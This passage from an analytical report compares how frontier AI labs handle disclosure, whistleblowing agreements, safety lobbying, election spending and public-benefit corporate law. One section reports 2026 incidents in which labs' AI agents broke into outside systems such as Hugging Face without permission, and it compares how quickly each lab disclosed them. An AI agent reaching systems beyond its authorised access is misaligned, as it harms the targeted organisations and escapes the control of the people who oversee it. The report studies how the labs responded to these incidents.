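Meta has gone further by enforcing such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case concerns Facebook, not AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude from it that criticizing the company can bring large penalties. The institute also scored companies on whether they state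 that such agreements can't prevent safety reports. Meta received 0, compared with 7 for OpenAI and 9 each for Anthropic and Google.

### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026, in which labs' AI agents reached outside systems without permission, are a harder test of candour because the labs had much to lose from admitting them. Several happened at about the same time. In the table, "unclear" means that a date is not firmly established, not that the lab kept quiet.

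| Lab and system | When it happened | When the lab learned | When it told those affected | When it told the public | Did a press report come first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear, but Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 21 July | No, but Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
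| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | No; coverage followed the next day |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal's questions came first |

OpenAI appears to have been the fastest to disclose a failure. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to the dates in its August technical report and press coverage. But it had little chance of keeping this secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and wanted to know who was behind it. OpenAI deserves more credit for then publishing its technical report in August alongside separate accounts by METR and Redwood, two outside research organisations.

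No known press report forced Anthropic to disclose its incidents, although OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had made it natural for journalists to ask other labs the same question. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents three to four months after the earliest one, and Google took about four months, so the delay does not distinguish the two labs. A fair comparison would start from the day each lab realised what its models had done. Anthropic was prompt if it discovered the break-ins in late July, but about as slow as Google if it had known since April. Without those dates, the clearest difference is that Google waited for the press before disclosing.

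That difference is consistent with an effect of legal form, since Google is the conventional company. But Meta, whose legal form is just as conventional, announced its incident six days after Anthropic. A pattern is also hard to find among only four labs, and xAI had no comparable incident on record.

### Legal form, size or law?

Company size does not explain the scores well. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but the first figure leaves out xAI, which they list as an established firm. Recalculating from the companies' individual scores gives about 41 for established firms and 40 for start-ups. The established firms lead only because of IBM, which scored 95. Among the five labs, Google and Meta are both very large, but Google scored ten points higher.

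IBM's result also weakens the case that legal form affects disclosure. No nonprofit or trust controls IBM, yet it earned nine of the ten points for risks and safeguards, two more than either Anthropic or OpenAI. IBM sells to businesses, which want to know the risks of building a product on another company's model. Wan and colleagues think this gives companies that sell to businesses a stronger reason to be open. They conclude that disclosure mainly reflects how much priority a company gives it.

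A lab's legal form requires little disclosure, except that benefit corporations must report on how they pursue their stated benefit. Governance designed to protect a lab's mission may still encourage it to publish its risk tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI do this better than the other three labs. Their founders' shared background explains this difference at least as well. The two labs have no clear advantage on whistleblowing, and OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements are evidence against one.

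Disclosure law has a more visible influence, though one that is easily overstated. Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on the transparency index than those that had not. But the code appeared while the researchers were already scoring, so it probably didn't cause the difference. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

The evidence from California is better. S.B. 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta is developing a procedure for AI risks that covers such dangers in almost the same words. OpenAI and Anthropic already had whistleblowing policies, and both updated them in the first three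 months after the law took effect. xAI's low score is based partly on survey answers from 2025, so it may not reflect how the company responded to the law.

The law partly explains what all five labs now publish about their models and promise their employees, but it does much less to make them announce incidents. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not qualify. The state also keeps the reports confidential. The public learned of the 2026 break-ins through the labs' own announcements, a victim's statement and a newspaper's questions.

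## How have the labs lobbied on safety regulation?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's disclosure law, first proposed a stricter bill. The legislature passed it in 2024 over objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor vetoed it. Lobbying lets a lab influence the rules for its competitors as well as for itself. If mission control makes a lab more willing to put safety ahead of profit, OpenAI and Anthropic should support binding safety rules, including ones that would cost them money, more often than Google, Meta and xAI do.

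### Who has supported which rules?

Most of the labs' recorded lobbying on safety concerns six measures:

- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that offer AI in the European Union. Its voluntary Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.
- California's SB 1047 (2024) would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors.
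- California's SB 53 (2025) is the state's law on safety frameworks and incident reports.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 is a safety bill for frontier developers that the state legislature passed in 2026.
- Federal preemption means a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1.

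The table shows each lab's position and who expressed it. It relies mainly on the record the Future of Life Institute compiled up to June 2026, so "none found" means only that the institute recorded no position. The entries on the EU code and on Anthropic's and OpenAI's reactions to the RAISE Act come from the companies' public statements.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
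| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | None found | Company: wanted lighter duties for general-purpose models | Company: opposed calling such models "high-risk" | Company: opposed strict duties, wanted open-source exemptions | None found |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |
| SB 1047 | Company: sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Company: opposed | Company: opposed | Company: opposed | Musk: supported |
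| SB 53 | Company: endorsed | Company: no direct position, but urged California to follow federal rules | Trade association: opposed | None found | None found |
| RAISE Act | Co-founder: criticised an early version; company: welcomed the law | Company: welcomed the law | Industry groups: opposed | Industry groups: opposed | None found |
| SB 315 | Company: endorsed | Company: endorsed | Trade association: opposed | Trade association: opposed | None found |
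| Preemption (2025) | Chief executive: opposed | Company: supported | Company: favoured federal rules over state ones | Company: supported | None found |

The mission-controlled labs appear more favourable to regulation in recent disputes over state bills, but the evidence about the others is mostly indirect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315. TechNet, another association that represents Google, opposed SB 53, arguing that its scope was too broad and that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. An association can oppose a bill that some of its members would accept, and outsiders rarely learn who pushed for the position. Still, members pay for this lobbying and can publicly disagree with it.

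OpenAI's record on the EU AI Act doesn't fit the prediction. In 2023, when a nonprofit fully controlled it, OpenAI lobbied European officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for a specific use. Google similarly argued that regulation should target the applications that other companies build on a model. This approach would have moved much of the legal burden from the labs to their customers.

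The labs split differently over the EU code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, although Google said that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. The two founder-controlled labs, Meta and xAI, did not. xAI signed the part on safety and objected mainly to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

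In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) opposed preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". This is consistent with both its earlier support for state action and its remark that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, because a lab can prefer a national law and still object to cancelling state laws before one exists. The Future of Life Institute instead treats the remark as a departure from the earlier support.

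### One bill, five labs

SB 1047 is the best of these measures for comparing the labs, because each company or its chief executive took a side on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters dated 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

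The founder-controlled labs also disagreed about SB 1047. Meta lobbied against the bill, objecting to its requirements for risk assessments before release. Five days after the two letters, Elon Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass it. One mission-controlled lab and one founder therefore supported the bill and the others opposed it, so a lab's legal form would not have helped predict its position.

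OpenAI's later change of position is also hard to attribute to its legal form. It opposed SB 1047 under full nonprofit control and endorsed SB 315 after its October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit could appoint the whole board at both times, so its control does not explain the change. The restructuring might explain it, but it gave investors a more conventional stake in the company, which critics would have expected to make OpenAI less friendly to regulation. The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions could have had the opposite effect, but nobody has produced evidence that they applied this duty to lobbying.

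Musk supported SB 1047 about three months after xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation. He said he had favoured AI regulation for more than 20 years, so his beliefs explain his position better than his company's legal form does. He may also have welcomed restrictions on OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, although the bill would probably have applied to xAI's largest models too. xAI took no recorded position on the bill, and the Future of Life Institute found no xAI position on any of the later state bills. Musk's support shows that a founder can back regulation without a public mission in the company's charter, but it doesn't establish that xAI would have accepted the cost of complying.

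Anthropic supported SB 1047 after helping to weaken it. In July 2024, the company told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new state agency to oversee frontier models. It preferred that companies write their own safety plans and be held liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators dropped the agency and limited the state's power to sue before a disaster.

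People who wanted a strong law could fairly count these changes as a loss. Anthropic argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, and a narrower bill also stood a better chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably had little to do with this, since it had chosen only one director by August 2024 and Anthropic's position closely matched what its founders had said about regulation elsewhere.

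### Why would a lab ask for regulation?

Anthropic says its motive is worry about the technology, and it has asked for rules that would apply to its own products. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments should be able to stop the release of AI systems that fail safety standards. He also wanted independent auditors to test models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research.

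The timing makes this request more credible. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the company had seen how much such a power could harm it. Three weeks after the government lifted that order, Anthropic (2026) said governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and that transparency alone was "insufficient". However, a lab that has faced an abrupt order might want a law with clear standards simply because it would be more predictable.

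PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation to hold back its competitors, and call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while continuing to improve it. The first accusation is economically plausible, because auditing and reporting cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one and so take up a larger share of the small company's budget. Anthropic replies that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That would protect small start-ups, but not a medium-sized company just reaching the frontier.

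Google and Meta have usually opposed regulation, although they can most easily afford its costs, which suggests that it doesn't mainly help large companies against small ones. A narrower accusation of self-interest is more plausible for Anthropic, which already does much of what the proposed laws require, so a law would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on AI chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on another company's outputs. Both policies would hurt Chinese competitors, but they could also make dangerous AI harder to obtain, so Anthropic could support them out of self-interest, concern for safety, or both.

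OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly justified opposing state bills by saying they want one national rule. Following fifty different laws could be expensive, and in August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to "harmonize" California's requirements with federal and international ones. But the United States had no national safety law for frontier models, so opposing a state bill in favor of a national rule meant having no binding rule in the meantime. In its 2025 proposals for the federal government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI also warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy", an objection that could apply to federal rules too.

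This preference may still be sincere. When OpenAI endorsed SB 315, it argued that states needed a common baseline. A company that cared mostly about consistency could accept similar state laws as a substitute for a national one, while a company that used consistency as an excuse would keep opposing them. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore evidence that its preference is sincere.

The bills also became milder, so a lab could move from opposition to support without changing its policy views. SB 1047 would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Before signing the RAISE Act, Hochul secured changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had criticised the earlier version in June 2025 as too broad and as threatening smaller companies with large fines. The bill's sponsors disagreed, saying it covered only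 the largest developers.

The shift to milder bills explains OpenAI's and Anthropic's reactions to the RAISE Act fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic asked in 2026 for more than the new state laws required. Anthropic had previously thought disclosure was enough, but by then its models were becoming much better at hacking, which is a reason to want stronger rules.

Some critics discount what labs ask for in public. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* contrasts OpenAI's proposals for reducing AI's risks and sharing its benefits with the lobbying record of the company and its partner Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute likewise recommends that OpenAI and Google align their policy positions with what they or their leaders say about safety.

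### Who paid for the campaigns?

Two networks that disagree about AI regulation spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future also opposed candidates who wanted to stop the building of data centres. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, supports stricter safeguards. Both networks use super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates' campaigns.

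The table separates company money from the personal money of people connected with each lab.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network | $40 million | Policy work and public education |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Elections |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, half of what they had pledged | Elections |
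| Meta | Four super PACs | $65 million, with $25 million refunded | Elections |
| Elon Musk | Various | More than $445 million | Elections, with no specific focus on AI rules |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and the same amount in July. It says that neither donation may be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has some force, but Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* points out that Public First Action also supports two committees that give money to candidates. If Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said it had raised that amount by the end of June, so even after Anthropic's second donation, at least about 60% of the money had come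 from other donors.

Anthropic's $40 million in donations is about a two-thousandth of what the company raised when it listed its shares in November. The donations show which policies Anthropic prefers, but so small a sum is weak evidence that it would accept a large commercial loss to get them. Staff members also gave their own money, including $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times.

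Greg Brockman founded the super PAC Leading the Future with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, from filings that Fortune reviewed, that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave the super PAC $25 million each. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said that the company does not directly fund any super PAC. That is a reason to keep Brockman's donations separate from OpenAI's lobbying, but because he is the company's president, voters and politicians could reasonably suspect that he knew what would help it.

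*Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the Brockmans' total political giving in the cycle at $50 million and says most of it went to help Republicans. That total is separate from the $50 million the couple pledged to Leading the Future, the second half of which they never paid.

OpenAI's employees appear to have had more influence over political spending than its governing body. On 1 June, Kwon previewed for them a company statement on the subject. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI accepted a responsibility to be clear about its positions and how it promotes them. Staff objected strongly after Leading the Future campaigned against a New York politician, and in the autumn Brockman cancelled the second payment. *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that he called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI, while *How employees forced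 OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees with the cancellation.

The OpenAI Foundation has no obvious authority over how executives spend their own money. US tax law bars charities like the Foundation from supporting candidates. That may be one reason for OpenAI to stay out of elections as a company, but its president still helped create one of the largest political funds in the industry.

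Meta spent company money directly on elections, through committees it set up to support state candidates who favour the AI industry. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays a New York Times report that the committees refunded $25 million of their $65 million in the last weeks of the campaign. The remaining $40 million equals what Anthropic gave to Public First Action. Google also spent money on elections in California. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) calculates that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. These companies also care about social media, privacy and tax, so only part of that money concerned AI safety.

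### What did the money achieve?

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks became more cautious afterwards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Public opposition to data centres had made support from the AI industry a risk for candidates.

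Published totals for the two networks differ because they cover different kinds of spending. The narrowest include only spending for or against candidates for Congress. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, puts that spending at $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards and about $34 million for Leading the Future, up to 20 October. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives larger totals after the election, which probably include some state races and other costs: more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. In both counts the side that wanted stricter rules spent more, although Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left.

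Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its figures. Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly supported candidates in safe seats. In its largest effort in a competitive general-election race, super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

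Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Public First helped Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, win a seat in the House of Representatives, where he will be able to vote on federal preemption.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI went further than it had before and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state safety bills until Congress acted. That promise answers part of the criticism of OpenAI's earlier position, because the company no longer asks states to wait for a national law that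 may never come.

The proposal does not specify how strict the national rules should be or what would happen to state laws once those rules took effect. The phrase "until Congress acts" suggests that OpenAI expects a federal law to replace the state laws. If that law were weaker than California's or New York's, preemption could give the company much of what it wanted in 2025.

Donations by OpenAI's president, Brockman, also contradicted the company's new policy for a few weeks. He had financed a group that opposed strict state laws while OpenAI was endorsing one in Illinois, and he did not back out of his second payment until around the end of September. In October, according to Stan, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

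Labs of several legal forms signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but Congress had passed no mandatory safety law by the elections. Democrats then won a House majority, and some promised to regulate the industry. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. In practice that requires support from both parties, so blocking a law is much easier than passing one. OpenAI has not yet taken a position on a specific federal bill that would let the government stop it from releasing a model.

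## Why did three public benefit corporations behave so differently?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each been public benefit corporations, yet their records on releases, disclosure and lobbying differ widely. Part of the reason is that the law leaves each board to decide what the status means in practice. Another is that the three labs held the status in different years, and some of the conduct people compare dates from when one of them did not have it.

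### What Delaware requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. A company becomes a public benefit corporation by naming at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must then balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects.

The statute gives no weights for this balance. Suppose a board expects a three-month delay to cost $5 billion and to make criminals less likely to misuse a model. The board could satisfy the law by delaying for three months, for one month or not at all. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

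If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance competing interests as the law requires, the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says otherwise. That matters because Delaware companies may exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Owning stock does not in itself count as a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can vote to release a model early and keep this protection.

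Only stockholders can sue over the balance, because the directors owe no duty to members of the public, even those the company promised to benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore made a lawsuit far easier to bring. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth about $30 billion, but shareholders can now meet the ownership requirement with $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A group of worried citizens could raise that much, and so could investors who think Anthropic is too cautious. Both would face the same lenient test and the usual obstacles to suing on a company's behalf. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the 2% rule still applies, and only very large holders such as Microsoft and the Foundation can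 meet it alone.

At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement covering its public-benefit objectives, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. No outsider has to check the statement, and the company has to publish it only if its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI Group's first statement probably isn't due until October 2027. Anthropic's next one will be public in practice, since anyone who owns a share should receive it.

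A company drops its public benefit status by amending its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a special section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the current law does not. The ordinary procedure now applies, so the board proposes the amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F stock might provide that majority, but a board mostly elected by the trust would have to propose the change first.

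### How Nevada differs

xAI chose Nevada, where the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a company to have a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. Directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, employees, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. They need not put any of these first unless the company has said that it will give priority to a specific benefit. This is arguably a weaker duty than Delaware's, because a director can consider an effect and then disregard it.

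Nevada is stricter about reporting. A benefit corporation must send its shareholders a report every year and post it on its website, although it may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The board must state whether the company materially failed to pursue its purpose. The statute requires the company to assess itself against an independent body's standard, but nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that an outsider must assess the company's compliance, which the statute does not require.

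Any director, or any shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, can sue on the company's behalf over a missing report or a breach of duty, but the company owes no damages for failing to create a public benefit. Ending its public benefit status requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote.

### xAI's 13 months as a benefit corporation

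The *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal, dates xAI's formation to 9 March 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI started as an ordinary for-profit company, became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* instead refers to a filing in late November 2023. If xAI became a benefit corporation then, it kept the status for only about six months.

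Nevada's voting rule did not stop xAI from giving up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk was the company's only director, according to Fan and Nguyen, so no other director could oppose the change or sue over it. On 26 May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. The investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but the timing alone does not show that they asked for one, and Anthropic has raised far more as a benefit corporation.

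xAI went on claiming the status in court. In November 2024 it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. xAI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that wants AI development to be safe and responsible "for all stakeholders and society at large". By then, xAI had been an ordinary company for six months. It repeated the description in May 2025, in xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). A court order had limited what the plaintiffs could change in that version, which partly excuses the repetition but not the original claim.

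Other people believed the claim. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called xAI a Nevada public benefit corporation in court papers, although it was fighting xAI at the time and had good reason to check. Fortune (2025) listed xAI among benefit corporations in May, and Fan and Nguyen had done the same that spring. The termination became widely known only in August 2025. That month, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former employee described the company simply as "a Nevada corporation".

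xAI probably owed at least one annual benefit report. If its financial year followed the calendar, the report for 2023 would normally have been due by 29 April 2024, shortly before the company gave up the status. The Future of Life Institute quotes the reporting rule in its account of xAI but cites no report from the company.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Fan and Nguyen question whether the deal was in the interest of both companies' shareholders, since Musk was on both sides. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired xAI. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, Musk would have had to consider the public's interests in both deals, and any merger that ended that status would have needed two-thirds of the votes in every class.

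### When did the three labs hold the status?

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 to May 2024 | Benefit corporation; trust set up during 2023 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Benefit corporation with Musk as sole director |
| May 2024 to October 2025 | Benefit corporation with a trust | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Ordinary company |
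| Since October 2025 | Benefit corporation with a trust | Benefit corporation under the Foundation | Ordinary company, owned by SpaceX since February 2026 |

The three labs were never public benefit corporations at the same time, because xAI gave up the status 17 months before OpenAI adopted it. Some of the most striking contrasts between them are therefore not evidence about how benefit corporations behave. xAI had been an ordinary company for more than a year when it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, and when it weakened the wording of its safety framework a month later.

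The 13 months when both xAI and Anthropic were public benefit corporations offer less to compare. Anthropic published a safety framework and kept its models' weights private, while xAI published the weights of Grok-1 but no safety framework. But xAI released its first model only in November 2023 and was still trying to catch up with the leading labs, so it had less reason than Anthropic to worry about dangerous capabilities.

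The overlap is short, but it comes close to testing public benefit status by itself. Anthropic's trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, only at the end of May 2024, according to Fan and Nguyen. For almost all of the overlap, then, neither lab had a director chosen by a body with a public mission, although Anthropic's managers knew that the trust would gain power later. The labs still behaved differently, and Nevada's stricter reporting rules can't explain why, since they applied to the lab that published less about safety.

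OpenAI and Anthropic have both been benefit corporations since October 2025. Both have restricted dangerous models and supported a state safety bill, but in November 2026 Anthropic paused general releases while OpenAI kept launching models. Each lab also has a trust or foundation above it, so comparing the two cannot show what effect benefit corporation status has on conduct.

### Does the status need a trust or foundation?

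xAI did not publish a safety framework while it was a public benefit corporation, so benefit status alone is not enough to make a lab publish one. The status may still have an effect when combined with other factors.

Public benefit status and a trust could work together in a similar way. The status allows directors to give up profit for the public, and a trust can choose directors who want to. At an ordinary company, those directors would have to defend each sacrifice as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors chosen by the trust can also refuse to propose dropping the status, whereas at xAI the only director was the founder.

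To detect such a joint effect, a researcher would need to compare labs that have both features with labs that have one or neither:

| | Mission body can elect most directors | No mission body with that power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Benefit corporation** | Anthropic in recent years; OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic in its early years; xAI, 2023–24 |
| **Not a benefit corporation** | OpenAI before October 2025 | Google DeepMind; Meta; xAI since May 2024 |

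Labs have existed with all four combinations of having or lacking public benefit status and a controlling mission body, but each combination includes only one to three labs. The two labs that had the status without a controlling mission body behaved in opposite ways. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, before it had a trust, while xAI released three versions of Grok in its first 14 months. OpenAI is the only lab that added the status while a mission body was already in control, so it is the best case for testing whether the status has any effect beyond that of the mission body.

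### Permission to hold back, but no duty

Defenders of public benefit status value it mainly as legal protection for directors. If Anthropic's stockholders sued over the pause on releases, the directors could say openly that they had accepted lower profits to protect the public, without needing a business reason. This protection matters most in a takeover bid like Musk's for Twitter.

However, the same legal protection covers directors who choose profit. A board that considers a model's dangers and releases it the next day complies with the statute, provided a reasonable person could approve the decision. Stockholders are best placed to sue, but many of them gain financially from an early release.

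In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, doubts that socially minded investors will keep restraining themselves once money is short. He applies this to OpenAI, which needed more capital than donors would give and planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Investors did get a more conventional stake in October 2025, as his argument would suggest. But the nonprofit kept control after public opposition and talks with two attorneys general, so outside pressure also had some effect.

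Fan and Nguyen think unusual corporate structures have too many weaknesses and would prefer a law requiring every AI start-up to form a safety committee on its board. This would turn part of the permission into a duty, but the committee would be only as independent as its members. At xAI in 2023, Musk would have been the committee's only possible member.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the best-known court case about an AI lab's legal form, does not test benefit corporation law. The May 2025 version lists 21 claims, including fraud, breach of charitable trust and antitrust violations, and none relies on a benefit corporation statute. OpenAI was not yet a benefit corporation at the time. A test in Delaware would need stockholders with a large enough holding to sue and a board decision that no sensible person could defend. A careful board can nearly always make its decision defensible by recording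 that it weighed the public's interests first.

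## Did OpenAI's conduct change when its structure changed?

OpenAI was nine years old when it became a benefit corporation, and it had changed its structure before. Comparing its conduct before and after a change avoids some of the problems of comparing it with xAI or Anthropic, because Sam Altman has helped to lead OpenAI from the beginning. But the people involved also changed. By September 2024, nine of OpenAI's eleven founders had left or gone on extended leave, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025).

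### From charity to benefit corporation

| From | Who controlled the company | Directors' duties | Investors' claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | A nonprofit board that chose its own successors | To the charitable mission | None, because the money came from donors |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit board, which also controlled a new for-profit arm | To the mission, ahead of profit | A share of profits up to a cap |
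| November 2023 | The nonprofit board, with mostly new directors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, through special shares in the company | To balance several interests in general, but to the mission alone on safety | Ordinary shares with no cap on profits |

OpenAI's first investors under the 2019 structure could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Feldman and colleagues quote an *Observer* article that called this cap so high that "it might as well not exist". The limit on investors' control was stricter. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Conversation.

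The change of November 2023 altered none of these rules. After the board dismissed Altman and then took him back, new directors replaced most of its members. The effect of new directors can therefore be examined separately from the effect of a new legal form. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

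In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, exchanging the old capped rights to profits for ordinary shares. The nonprofit now owns only 26% of the company but still appoints every director. The Conversation confuses ownership with control when it argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The nonprofit did give up its claim to all profits above the cap. Before the recapitalisation, directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. That duty now covers only decisions about safety and security.

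Microsoft's position changed too. Fortune (2025) reports that it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from it. Microsoft also kept its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Contracts of this size give Microsoft influence over OpenAI beyond its voting rights.

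### The plan that OpenAI abandoned

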